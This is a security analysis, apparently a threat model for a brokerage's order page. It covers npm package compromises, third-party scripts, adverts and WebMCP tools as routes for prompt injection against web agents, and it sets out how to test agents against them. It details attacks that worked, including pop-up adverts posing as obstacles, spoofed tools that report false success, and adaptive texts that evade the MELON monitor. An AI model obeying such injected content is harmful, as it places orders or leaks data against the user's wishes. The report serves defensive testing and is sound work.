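The largest npm attacks of 2026 mostly targeted developers' computers and build servers. On 31 March, an attacker hijacked the account of a maintainer of axios, a package that web pages and servers use to send requests. Datadog reports that two malicious versions were available for about three hours. Installing either version also installed a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of the computer. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group, and AWS has since linked the chalk and debug compromise to the same group with medium confidence.

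Datadog counts more than 100 million axios downloads a week, while Microsoft puts the figure at over 70 million. According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after release and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. The attack had no reported effect on page content, but axios often runs in browsers, so the same access could have put code on pages. An attacker who controls a build server can also change any page assembled there.

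The axios case also shows that proof of origin helps only if the registry refuses releases that lack it or the installing team checks for it. After the chalk hijack, Eriksen told Krebs on Security that popular packages should have to prove that each release comes from a trusted source. The axios release before the malicious one had come through npm's trusted publishing system, which ties a release to an automated build, but the hijacked account could still publish without it.

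On 19 May, an attacker used another hijacked account to publish 637 malicious versions of 317 packages in 22 minutes. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* lists several packages that websites use to display charts and dates, including echarts-for-react, which has 3.8 million downloads a month. The malicious code stole credentials for cloud services, so its target was again the company building the site.

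In two attacks in July, malicious code ran when a program loaded the package instead of during installation. The first bad version of jscrambler, published on 11 July, still ran during installation, but Wiz reports that later versions ran on loading, which let them avoid checks that look only at installation scripts. Sharma (2026) describes the same approach in two Joyfill packages of interface components on 28 July, where the attacker put the code in the prebuilt bundles. Both attacks still tried to steal from the computer, and neither is reported to have changed what visitors saw.

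The best 2026 precedent for a changed page comes from a smaller package, art-template. SafeDep's *art-template npm Hijack Delivers iOS Browser Exploit Kit* reports that a Malaysian company offered to acquire the package from its author in November 2024. The author checked the company's registration, found nothing wrong, and handed the package over. The new owners published contaminated versions in March 2025 and in May and June 2026.

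These versions changed only the part of the package that runs in browsers. The changed code added a script from an outside server to every page that used it. That script tracked all visitors and opened an invisible frame for those with iPhones. An exploit kit in the frame tried to break into the phone and reach cryptocurrency wallets. By July, the outside server was sending visitors to a gambling site instead.

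Art-template has only about 33,600 downloads a week, but its compromised versions stayed on npm much longer than chalk's. The version published on 19 May was available for more than five weeks, until the attackers withdrew it themselves after releasing a replacement. SafeDep could not confirm that the code harmed any visitor.

The package is a template engine, which turns data into HTML, so its owners could have altered labels as easily as they added a script. They sent the exploit kit only to iPhones and returned an almost empty file to anyone who requested the script outside a page. A reviewer who downloaded the script directly would therefore have found nothing malicious.

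### No known case of text for web agents

None of these incidents is known to have involved a package that planted text for web agents. The attackers stole credentials, redirected payments or attacked phones, and the protesters wrote messages for people. Compromised packages have reached web pages, but using one for the kind of attack described in AdvAgent or EIA remains hypothetical.

AWS expects attackers to put more hidden instructions in packages to persuade AI code scanners that malicious code is safe. These instructions could be in comments, documentation or test files. Most would never reach a customer's agent, because bundlers normally remove comments and leave out files that the page doesn't use. A threat model should distinguish attacks on code scanners from attacks on web agents, since finding an injection in a package's documentation does not show that anyone has attacked a web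 agent.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for stolen passwords. Report URI's *Compromised npm Packages Reaching the Browser* (2026) argues that such attacks are always detectable because stolen data has to leave the browser, which makes the page connect to an unfamiliar server. That is true of EIA, which sends the user's details to the attacker, but not of AdvAgent's share swap. There, a package rewrites one label and the agent then sends an ordinary order to the brokerage, so someone watching the page's connections would see nothing new.

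Reading the public source code may not help either. Report URI points out that attackers usually steal publishing access and leave the source repository alone, so the repository can look clean while npm distributes a compromised package.

### Abandoned, lookalike and invented packages

Some developers take avoidable risks when they choose packages, such as relying on one that nobody maintains. Art-template's last genuine version came out in November 2018, six years before its author gave it away, yet it still had tens of thousands of downloads a week. A long gap between releases makes a takeover easier to miss, because users have no recent releases to compare with the new owner's. It also means that a project that accepts any later 4.x version will install whatever the new owner publishes first.

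A clean new version of a compromised package does not show that the danger is over. Report URI describes a template library that was cleaned up and then compromised again, and the servers Report URI lists match those in the art-template attack. SafeDep found no injected code in the art-template version of 14 March 2025, but the same buyers controlled the package throughout.

Another mistake is to install a package with a name similar to the intended one. The axios attackers exploited this kind of similarity by making their contaminated versions depend on "plain-crypto-js", an imitation of the real package crypto-js. A developer glancing through a list of installed packages might not notice the difference.

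Companies can also install the wrong package without a typing error. Many keep private packages on an internal registry, and a badly configured tool may fetch a public package of the same name instead. Security researchers call this dependency confusion. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) found an attacker exploiting it through 33 npm packages that imitated the internal names of real organisations.

AI coding tools are another source of wrong package names. A model may recommend a package that does not exist, and an attacker who predicts the invented name can register it first, an attack AWS calls slopsquatting. It works even if the developer never mistypes a name or visits a malicious site. If a coding agent installs packages without human review, nobody checks the name's origin first.

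AWS gives no figure for how often models invent package names or how often attackers have registered one in time. The rate would depend on the model and on whether the tool checks the registry before it answers. The useful figure for the brokerage is how many of the packages its own AI tools propose do not exist or appeared only recently.

### How many sites pick up a bad version

The most common risk is to leave versions unpinned, so that each build installs the newest version within the allowed range. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a bad version is available for two hours, and many sites rebuild once a day at random times. The chance that a particular site's build falls within those two hours is

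2 / 24 ≈ 8.3%

So about 8% of the unpinned sites pick up the bad version. Sites with an older version in their lockfile don't, no matter how often they rebuild.

If a site rebuilds n times a day at independent random times and the bad version is available for L hours, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − L/24)^n

The table uses the approximate times for three of the npm attacks.

| Time available | One build a week | One build a day | Five builds a day |
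|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (chalk and debug) | 1.2% | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| 3 hours (axios) | 1.8% | 12.5% | 48.7% |
| 8 hours (DuckDB packages) | 4.8% | 33.3% | 86.8% |

Teams that release updates often are more likely to install the bad version, but they may also replace it sooner. A site that rebuilds at ten every morning and installs the bad version will serve it until ten the next day, unless someone intervenes. Every agent that orders a share in those 24 hours gets the contaminated page, even though npm offered the package for only two hours. Caches can keep the page in circulation even longer.

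The calculation assumes that the version range allows the bad release, that the package ends up in the browser's bundle, and that the site publishes each build immediately. A team that tests its builds for a day before release may hear about the attack in time. Real builds also don't happen at random times. The chalk attack began at around 9 a.m. US Eastern time on a Monday, when American developers were starting work, so the true share may have been higher for their sites. The axios attack took place late in the evening, Eastern time.

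Wiz's finding of malicious code in 10% of cloud environments does not confirm the calculated 8.3%, and the two figures are close only by coincidence. Wiz counted whole environments, with different numbers of builds and different rules for choosing versions.

The result of zero for locked sites also holds only if nobody updates the highlighter during the two hours. If a developer does, the lockfile records the bad version, and later builds will try to install it again. Report URI notes that a lockfile guarantees everyone builds the same code but doesn't guarantee that the code is safe.

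## Account for scripts, adverts and tools loaded when the page opens

A lockfile covers only the code the brokerage builds into its own files. When a customer opens the order page, the browser also fetches content directly from other companies' servers, including the analytics script and the advert beside the form. Those companies can change what they send at any time, without a new release of the brokerage's site.

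This route can spread an attack faster than a contaminated package. A bad package version available for two hours would enter about 8% of the unpinned sites that rebuild once a day. A live script that was malicious for the same two hours would reach every site that loads it, except where a visitor's browser had saved an earlier copy. The danger may also pass sooner, because visitors get the clean script once its owner restores it and any saved malicious copies expire. The outside server answers each visitor separately, so it could send the malicious version only to agents.

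### Scripts in the page and documents in frames

Browsers separate content by origin, which is the combination of a protocol, a server name and a port. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin cannot read or change a document from another. A script takes the origin of the page that runs it, whichever server supplied it. The difference between these two lines of HTML is therefore much larger than it looks:

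```
<script src="https://analytics.example/count.js"></script>
<iframe src="https://chat.example/widget"></iframe>
```

The first line gives the analytics company the same power over the order page as the brokerage's own code. Its script can read the number of shares as the agent types it, rewrite the label of the stock box, and send requests to the brokerage as the customer. The second line loads a support chat into a frame. Because the frame keeps the chat company's origin, that company's code can't read or edit the order form, though it can show anything inside the frame. The chat company can learn little about the brokerage's page beyond what the page sends to the frame in messages.

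Some companies supply a script that creates a frame. The script gives the company control of the whole page, however small the frame looks, so a defender should check how the page loads each service.

A web agent weakens this separation because its harness can put the order form, the chat and the advert into one prompt or one screenshot. The browser still prevents the advert's frame from typing in the stock box, but a sentence in that frame can influence a model that can type there. Iqbal quotes the browser company Brave, which calls the same-origin policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions in page content.

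Browsers also wait for a user's click before allowing some sensitive operations, and they show the site's address so that the user can check it. Iqbal points out that these safeguards assume a person is performing each action and looking at each page.

Giving the model the browser's record of where each element came from would solve only part of the problem. Iqbal found that browsers record 58.7% of third-party elements as coming from the site itself.

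### How many companies a page lets in

The 2025 edition of Web Almanac's *Third Parties*, which analyses pages crawled by the HTTP Archive project, found third parties on at least 90% of pages. On the thousand most popular sites, the median page made 129 third-party requests on a desktop computer and 106 on a phone. Across all sites, the medians were 83 on a desktop computer and 79 on a phone.

The number of requests rose from the year before, by 15 on the most popular sites, while the median number of third-party domains fell. Sites may not be using fewer outside companies, because some now give an outside company's server a name under their own domain or pass data to the company from their own servers, and the Web Almanac counts both as first-party. Its crawler also doesn't scroll, so it misses content that loads further down the page. A change in the counting rule can't explain the fall,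 because the minimum number of pages a third party must appear on to be counted dropped from 50 in the 2024 edition to five in the 2025 edition, which should have raised the count.

The brokerage may have a contract with its analytics company, but the analytics script may load another script from a company the brokerage has never heard of. If both scripts run in the page, they have the same rights, no matter how many other scripts were involved in loading them.

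*The Chain of Implicit Trust* (2019) traced these chains on the home pages of the 200,000 most popular sites and found them on about half, more often on the more popular ones. A follow-up, *A Study of Third-party Resources Loading on Web* (Ikram, Masood and colleagues, 2022), gives the same share and finds that 84.91% of sites have chains of fewer than three levels, while a few have chains of more than 30.

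The figure of one half may be too low. Ikram and colleagues also report that 68.3% of sites load Google Analytics through another third party, so at least that share would have such chains. The newer Almanac data gives a median chain depth of three and a maximum of 2,285. The older studies counted sites instead of measuring chains, so the figures don't show whether chains have grown.

Ikram and colleagues found that the share of resources supplied by advertising domains rose from 23.1% at the first level of the chain to 37.3% at the second and 46.2% at the third. A site that signs up with one advertising network is therefore likely to load content from companies it didn't choose.

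Ikram and colleagues also checked the third parties with VirusTotal. At least ten of its scanners flagged 1.2% of them, yet 73% of sites loaded something from a flagged third party. A few very popular companies account for much of that reach, and the study's definition of "suspicious" includes companies that mishandle personal data, so the figure doesn't mean that 73% of sites served malware.

### How a trusted script turns hostile

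*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Ferdman and Nikiforakis, 2025) describes two ways an honest site can start serving a malicious script without changing its own code. The script's owner may let the domain name expire, so that someone else can register it and answer requests for the script. Or the domain may stay registered while the script's content changes, because an attacker has broken in or the company has decided to make the script do something new.

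The polyfill.io case of 2024 falls between the two. A polyfill is a script that gives older browsers features they lack, and many sites loaded theirs live from polyfill.io. The domain changed owner, and the script later began redirecting visitors. According to So and colleagues, hundreds of thousands of sites were affected, though this count doesn't show how many people the script redirected. A developer could have read the script carefully when adding it and reviewed every later release of the site without seeing the change. But a developer who knew about the problem could stop the site from requesting the script by deleting one line of HTML.

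Other cases that So and colleagues list came closer to the brokerage's order form. Attackers added card-stealing code to a chatbot on an online shop, which led to a $1.7 million fine. Others took over an expired domain and stole card details from dozens of shops. Another attack used an accessibility library to put cryptocurrency-mining code on more than 4,000 sites, including government sites. Editing the labels that agents read could be part of such a library's normal function, so an extra sentence in a label might attract little attention.

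As with the npm compromises, none of these attackers is known to have written text for web agents.

To block altered scripts, a site can record a script's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its exact contents, and the browser will then refuse any version whose hash differs. This works for a fixed version of a library, but most live scripts change too often. In a study of tens of thousands of domains cited by So and colleagues, only 3% of scripts had content that stayed the same. Sites can also list the servers that scripts may come from, but a domain stays on that list when it gets a new owner.

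### An attacker who only buys an advert

Advertisers have far less access than the owner of a live script. In *AdInject*, Wang and colleagues tested an attacker who can only buy an advert. The advert can't contain code, and the attacker can't test it on the target agent first. The attacker also doesn't know the user's task, so the same advert has to work on every agent that sees it.

The advert is designed to look like an obstacle. It has the heading of an urgent notice, a message saying that it is covering content the task requires, and a button that supposedly closes it but is really the advert's link. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked the button, reasoning that the attacker would control everything on the page that opened.

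Wang and colleagues used 72 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working copies of websites, and 43 browser tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a whole computer. Of the OSWorld tasks, 26 took place on web pages and 17 involved the browser itself, for example clearing its history. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each experiment was repeated three times. The table gives the share of VisualWebArena tasks in which the agent clicked a pop-up advert. The last column covers agents that received a screenshot with a numbered mark on each element.

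| Backend | Accessibility tree | Tree and screenshot | Marked screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | 67% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 67% | 40% |

Adding a screenshot to the tree made all three models more likely to click. On OSWorld, the click rates were 78% to 96% for GPT-4o and 36% to 84% for the two Claude models. Wang and colleagues also tested two specialised agents. R-MCTS, which explores several sequences of actions before choosing one, clicked in 76% of the sequences it explored on VisualWebArena. UI-TARS, a small model trained to operate screens, clicked in only 22% to 24% of OSWorld tasks. Wang and colleagues write in their summary that success exceeded 60% in most scenarios. It did so in 17 of the 30 combinations they report.

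The advert's wording strongly affected how often the agent clicked. When GPT-4o read both the tree and the screenshot, it never clicked an ordinary coffee advert or one that told it to disregard its instructions. It clicked a false virus warning in 21% of tasks. An advert presented as an obstacle got clicks in 94%, probably because agents often have to close pop-ups. A defender who tests only with crude commands would wrongly conclude that this agent ignores adverts.

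Wang and colleagues then tailored the advert to each website without learning anything about the user. They gave GPT-4o the site's home page, asked it for ten tasks a visitor might have, and had it work those tasks into the advert's text. This raised the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using only the accessibility tree, from 38% to 64%. An advertiser on the brokerage site could guess that visitors want to buy shares, look up prices or check an account, and write the advert around those tasks.

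The size and position of an advert also affected how often agents clicked it. In tests with marked screenshots, an advert that covered 8% of the screen got clicks in 94% of tasks, compared with 38% for an advert half that size. Banners got clicks in 77% of tasks. Sidebar adverts, which most resemble the strip on the order page, got clicks in 81%, though that figure includes pop-ups on sites with no sidebar.

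Warnings in the agent's prompt helped only when they were very specific. General advice to ignore distractions or avoid adverts left the rate above 92%. Naming the deceptive button and telling the agent not to click it lowered the rate to 57% when the warning accompanied the user's task, but only to 89% when it was in the system prompt. A real attacker could evade such a warning by relabelling the button.

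These results overstate what a bought advert could do on many sites. Wang and colleagues used a script to write their adverts directly into the page, whereas an advertising network may put an advert in a frame. Chrome is designed to withhold unrelated frames from the model, so the model would not see that advert. Wang and colleagues also did not submit the advert to a real advertising company, which might have rejected it, and they acknowledge this limit.

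They also found that the attack barely affected the agent's success at its original task. But in their tests, a click closed the advert and left the agent on the same page. A click on a real advert would open the attacker's page, and the agent might not get back to the order.

The brokerage's threat model should list the advertiser and the advertising network separately. The advertiser supplies a message and may learn that someone clicked on it. If the network places adverts with a script in the page, anyone who compromises that script can read the order form, label the stock box as AdvAgent does, and change the text after seeing how the agent responds. The advertiser needs the agent to change an order, but whoever controls the script could change it without an agent. *AdInject*'s success rates measure clicks and don't show that an advert could make the agent buy a different share.

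### Tools that a page offers to agents

WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a page register tools, which are functions that an agent can call directly instead of reading the page's forms. The brokerage might register a tool called place_order, with fields for the company and the number of shares. The agent would receive the tool's name, its description and a list of its inputs, known as the schema. It could then order a share without finding the stock box.

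A script in the page can register tools too. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has compromised a third-party script on an honest site. The attacker can replace one of the site's tools, or add a tool with a description that makes it seem necessary for the agent's task.

They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks:

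- finding an article on AI safety and saving it to a knowledge base
- turning a week's sales data into a report and emailing it to managers
- applying a coupon and checking out at an online shop
- updating the driver for a graphics card

An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. The tool sent its data automatically, so in practice one call was enough. The last column shows how often the agent also finished the user's task.

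| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average ASR | Task finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the site's tool and register another under its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| Register a tool under that name before the site does | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Describe an added tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| Put that instruction near the start of a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
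| Combine a misleading description with other manipulation | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

In the first two attacks, the model sees a tool with the expected name and the genuine one is missing, so it has little to judge. A stronger model therefore doesn't help much, and Lee and colleagues got similar results with the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks that use misleading descriptions depend on how the model reads them, so their results vary more. In 40 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 never called the tool with the very long description.

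Users would probably notice most of the replacement attacks as tested, because the task usually failed at its first step. These failures came from how Lee and colleagues built the replacement tools, and they point out that a careful attacker could return a normal success message. On the brokerage site, a false place_order could receive the agent's correct order for Microsoft, submit one for NVIDIA and report that the Microsoft order had gone through.

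A script that can do this could also alter the order form, so the attacker doesn't need WebMCP to change the share. Tools help the attacker more when the goal is to learn the user's request. A tool can have an input for background information, and the agent may fill it with things the user never typed on the page. The study's success rates don't separate this information from data the script could have read anyway, so they don't show how much the attacker gains by using a tool.

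Timing matters for both kinds of attack. Lee and colleagues found that removing a tool and replacing it with a false one worked every time if the false tool was in place before the agent started. It never worked if the change came after the agent had read the list of tools, even if the agent hadn't called one yet. They conclude that the attacker has to act before the first call, but these results suggest the attacker has to act before the agent reads the list. The results are also hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the replacement happened during the task and still succeeded in 94% of runs.

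Misleading descriptions lost their effect more gradually. Describing an added tool as a required step worked in 82% of runs when the tool was added before any sensitive information had entered the task, 62% when it was added afterwards, and 28% when it was added just before the final action. A script that loads with the page is therefore better placed to mislead the agent than one that an advert or a chat window loads later.

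Another experiment varied the parts of a tool's definition. With a tool called audit_logger, an instruction in the description succeeded in 93% of runs on average. Marking the tool as read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, succeeded in 87%. Instructions in the schema worked every time on Gemini and never on the other two models. The read-only result is doubtful, because a similar test under a different tool name succeeded in only 6% of runs, averaged over the four tasks. The name audit_logger, which suggests a routine company procedure, may explain much of the difference.

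### Where WebMCP stands now

WebMCP is still an experiment. Chrome 149 began an origin trial of WebMCP, in which sites can sign up to use the unfinished feature with real visitors (PPC Land, *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers hands at last*). *Intent to Experiment*, Chromium's notice of the trial, lists the standard's outside technical review as pending. Chrome for Developers (2026), updated on 7 October, still describes WebMCP as under discussion and subject to change.

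Lee and colleagues tested a community-written substitute instead of Chrome's version and ran the agent outside the browser, so some of their attacks may work differently in Chrome, especially those that depend on how it handles two tools with the same name.

PPC Land reports that Chrome does not let a frame from another origin register tools unless the site allows it. Chrome for Developers (2026) adds, in security guidance last updated on 1 September, that other sites and their frames cannot see or use a page's tools by default. These rules would stop the brokerage's chat widget from offering a false place_order, but not the analytics script, because it runs with the brokerage's own origin. The guidance lists no protection against such a script.

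The guidance also asks developers to mark tools that only read information, so that agents can decide when to ask the user for confirmation. A malicious script could put the same mark on a tool that places orders, and an agent that skips confirmation for marked tools could then place an order without the user's approval. A recommended limit of 500 characters per description would exclude the 1,203-word version, but short misleading descriptions worked better. In separate advice for agent builders, Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that hidden instructions may appear in a tool's name, description or parameters.

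Lee and colleagues simulated two defences, and each prevented all the attacks it addressed from succeeding. One tied every tool name to the origin that first registered it and rejected later claims to the name. The other limited the data that third-party tools could receive. In most cases the agent still called the target tool, but no data reached the attacker.

Those results depend on knowing which tools come from a third party. In the simulation, software between the agent and the page applied the rule. A real browser would treat the analytics script and the brokerage's code as having the same origin, so it would also have to record which script registered each tool. Lee and colleagues recommend such a record but didn't build one in a browser.

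### What each supplier can do to the order page

The table applies when the order form is part of the brokerage's own page and the advertiser can supply only text, an image and a link. None of the four suppliers can read the user's full request unless the agent reveals it, but all of them can put text where the agent may read it.

| Supplier | What it can write | What it can read | How it changes |
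|---|---|---|---|
| Package built into the page | Any text, label or field outside other companies' frames, the order the form submits, and the page's WebMCP tools | The order form, account details shown on the page, and whatever the agent types there | The brokerage builds and publishes the site with a new version |
| Live script, such as analytics | The same as a package | The same as a package | Whoever controls the script's server edits it |
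| Widget in another company's frame, such as support chat | Its own frame only, with no WebMCP tools by default | Whatever the agent types in the frame, and anything the brokerage's page sends it | Whoever controls the widget's server edits it |
| Advert | Its own words and picture, and the page that its link opens | Nothing on the order page, though the advertiser may learn of a click | The advertising company accepts a new advert |

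## Test the agent against the chosen attacker

A test measures how well an agent resists one attacker, so the tester has to choose that attacker first. For the brokerage, it could be the contractor who can edit accessibility labels but not scripts and wants agents to buy NVIDIA instead of Microsoft. Testing against the advertiser or a compromised analytics script would require different pages and attack texts, and the result wouldn't apply to the contractor.

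### Fix the tasks and the attacker's access

The tester first records the user's requests, the agent's permissions, and the versions of the backend model and harness. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which reviews progress in AI agents, also recommends reporting the inference budget (how much computing the model may use) and the exact trust boundary. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test after an update and compare the results.

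*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by what they can see of the model. Some have full access, some see its output probabilities, and some see only its final output. The contractor is normally in the last group and uses a paid account to run the agent on a copy of the order page.

The tester must also decide how much the attacker knows about the user's request. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on web agents, includes two versions of each attack text, one that names the user's task and one that doesn't. Its main results use the version that names the task. The contractor falls between these two cases, knowing that the user wants to buy a share but not which one.

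Giving attackers extra access can greatly increase their success rate. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents StakeBench, a benchmark for agents that shop online. Its main attackers can write only reviews, ratings and sellers' product information. They succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and its backend. Attackers who could alter the user's request succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs.

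The attacker's goal matters just as much. With Browser Use, attacks that promoted a product from the category the user wanted succeeded in 71% of runs, compared with 31% for a product from another category. Replacing one share with another is a same-category attack. A tester who tries only goals far from the user's task, such as closing the account, will probably understate the risk to the order.

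### Copy the pages

AdvAgent and EIA used saved pages, which give every trial the same input but usually cover only one step. A working copy of the site, with fake accounts and money, lets the tester follow an order to the end. The brokerage can build one from its own software. An agent's builder usually can't copy other companies' sites this way, but can use public test sites such as WASP, which runs working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a forum like Reddit.

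In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 13 live public websites, using a controlled browser that replaced one picture on the page with an altered version. The sites never received the altered picture, and no other visitor saw it. A tester could change the label of the stock box in the same way, but would need a practice account to avoid placing real orders.

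Live pages also change between visits, which can break an attack prepared for one layout. Han and colleagues tested this with pictures altered to make the agent choose the attacker's listing. They prepared the pictures on many rearranged versions of each page, and the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points when the real page showed a new arrangement. An earlier attack prepared on a single screenshot succeeded 8% to 20% of the time on familiar arrangements and at most 5.5% of the time on new ones. A tester who has to use saved pages should therefore save several versions and reserve some for testing the finished attack.

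### Measure success without the attack

The agent should first do every task on clean pages. An agent that can't fill in the order form will rarely buy the wrong share, so its low attack success rate would look like good security.

A cautious agent can give the same false impression. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 in AgentDojo, a simulated environment with banking, travel and office tasks. No attack succeeded under the default prompt. But the model had often put off financial actions because it lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. Their definition of success was also strict, so an attack counted as a failure if the agent tried to obey the attacker but sent money to the wrong account.

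The clean runs should use the same tasks as the attacked runs. In WASP, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 82% of the users' tasks under attack, but only 19% of a set of clean tasks. Evtimov and colleagues chose easy tasks for the attacked runs and took the clean ones from a harder benchmark, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the attack.

Clean runs also show how often the attacker's outcome happens without an attack. In a small StakeBench experiment, agents chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi. They picked the 15-pack in 10% of clean runs, and in 77% after the researchers added false promotional claims to its picture. The attack therefore raised the rate by 67 percentage points. On the order page, the tester should count how often the agent buys NVIDIA when nobody has told it to, perhaps by choosing the wrong suggestion.

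Han and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without an attack. Each successful attack therefore changed the outcome from the clean run, but the attack success rate applies only to tasks the agent can already do. If an agent completes 60% of orders correctly and an attack redirects 90% of those, the attack redirects 54% of all orders, plus any it redirects among the other 40%.

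### Place text only where the attacker could write

To test the agent against the contractor, the tester should list every label and piece of help text that the contractor's account can edit, and put injections only in those. EIA's extra form field doesn't belong in this test, because the contractor can't add fields.

*MUZZLE* criticises test frameworks in which researchers choose the page and the injection's position by hand. A researcher may pick the one element the agent is certain to read, which makes the attack look more effective than it is, or may overlook a more effective position. Letting the simulated attacker choose from the whole list of editable places avoids both errors.

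The tester should save what the harness sends to the model in each trial. If the injected text isn't there, the harness stopped the attack, and the trial doesn't show whether the model would have resisted it. A later change to the harness could let the same text through.

### Set the number of attempts

The number of attempts can mean how many different texts the attacker may try, or how many times the tester runs the agent on each text. A test report should give both numbers.

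Extra texts help the attacker, but by an amount that is hard to predict. Yin and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded in 18.3% of cases with one text and 45.0% with the best of ten. If the ten attempts had been independent, with the same chance in every case, the second figure would have been

1 − (1 − 0.183)^10 ≈ 87%

The true figure is much lower because in some cases nearly every text fails, while in others the attack succeeds easily. The tester therefore has to run the attacker with the full number of texts rather than calculate the result from a single-text rate.

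The number of runs limits what a test with no successful attacks can show. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with the result.

| Trials, all without a successful attack | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
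| 50 | 5.8% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails in all 50 trials could therefore have a true success rate of about 6%. Many test sets are about this size or smaller. *Conartist* (2026), a November study of attacks on agents that operate computers, uses 24 attack cases for its Reddit scenario, and WASP has 84 trials for each agent.

### Let the attacker adapt to the defence

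A defence can block every attack in a public collection and still fail against someone who writes a new one for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

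Two of the defences tried to keep the model's attention on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. Nasr and colleagues then used a search in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising attack texts, and it succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against a model trained to resist injections rose from 2% to 96%.

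Knowing how the defence works can also help the attacker. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of MELON and in 95% with a full one. With the description, it produced texts that told the model to ignore the injected instructions during the second run. A tester should normally assume that the attacker knows the design, because vendors publish descriptions of their defences and attackers can buy the products.

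Human attackers are still worth including. Over 500 people joined a competition organised by Nasr and colleagues. On a selected subset of scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because so many of them were trying, but it shows that the search missed attacks that people could find.

These rates are not predictions for the contractor's label, because the researchers put no tight limit on computing, some of their attackers received a detector's confidence scores, and the agents in AgentDojo call software tools instead of reading web pages. Still, the results show that a low success rate for fixed texts is very weak evidence about an attacker who can experiment. Even when a strong adaptive test finds nothing, it shows only that the attackers in that test failed.

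If a defence restricts what the agent may do, the tester does not need to persuade the model. *ceLLMate* (2025), which describes such a defence, replaces the agent with scripts that carry out the attacker's actions directly. The brokerage could test its order limits the same way with a script that tries to buy NVIDIA. If the limits block the script's order, they will also block the same order from the agent, whatever text the attacker writes.

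### Decide what counts as success

An agent may start to obey an attacker without completing the attacker's goal, so Evtimov and colleagues count diversion and completion separately. They used 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. A language model read the record of each run and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from its task. A fixed rule then checked the site to see whether the agent had completed the attacker's goal.

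| Backend and what the agent received | Diverted | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accessibility tree | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tree sent as low-priority tool output | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1, tree sent as low-priority tool output | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

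For o1, the attack diverted the agent in 72 of 84 trials but achieved the attacker's goal in only 14. The agents often became confused halfway, for example by clicking unrelated elements. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence", and the protection may disappear as agents improve. The diversion rate is therefore a useful warning about more capable agents, though newer models may be better at recognising an injection.

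Other papers sometimes omit this distinction. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for "attack success rates between 16% and 86%" without explaining that the 86% includes agents that only started to comply. A reader could easily mistake the 86% for the share of attacks that caused damage.

**Model output and browser action.** A model's answer is text, and the harness has to extract a command from it and find the matching element on the page. If the model answers "click element 3" but the page has reordered its listings, element 3 may no longer be the attacker's. Han and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the browser clicks the attacker's element. By this measure, their attack succeeded in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the best of three earlier attacks.

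The altered pictures made the attacker's command more probable on every unrelated model tested, but the browser carried it out in only 4.5% to 23.8% of cases. A tester who looked only at output probabilities would have reported progress for an attack that usually failed.

Han and colleagues got the 91.9% figure with full access to the agents' code and to the weights of the older open models the agents ran on, so it doesn't apply to a black-box attacker. EIA, one of the earlier attacks they tested, succeeded 5% to 10% of the time, but they had changed its goal from filling in a field to clicking a listing. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the 70% that Liao and colleagues reported for stealing personal data.

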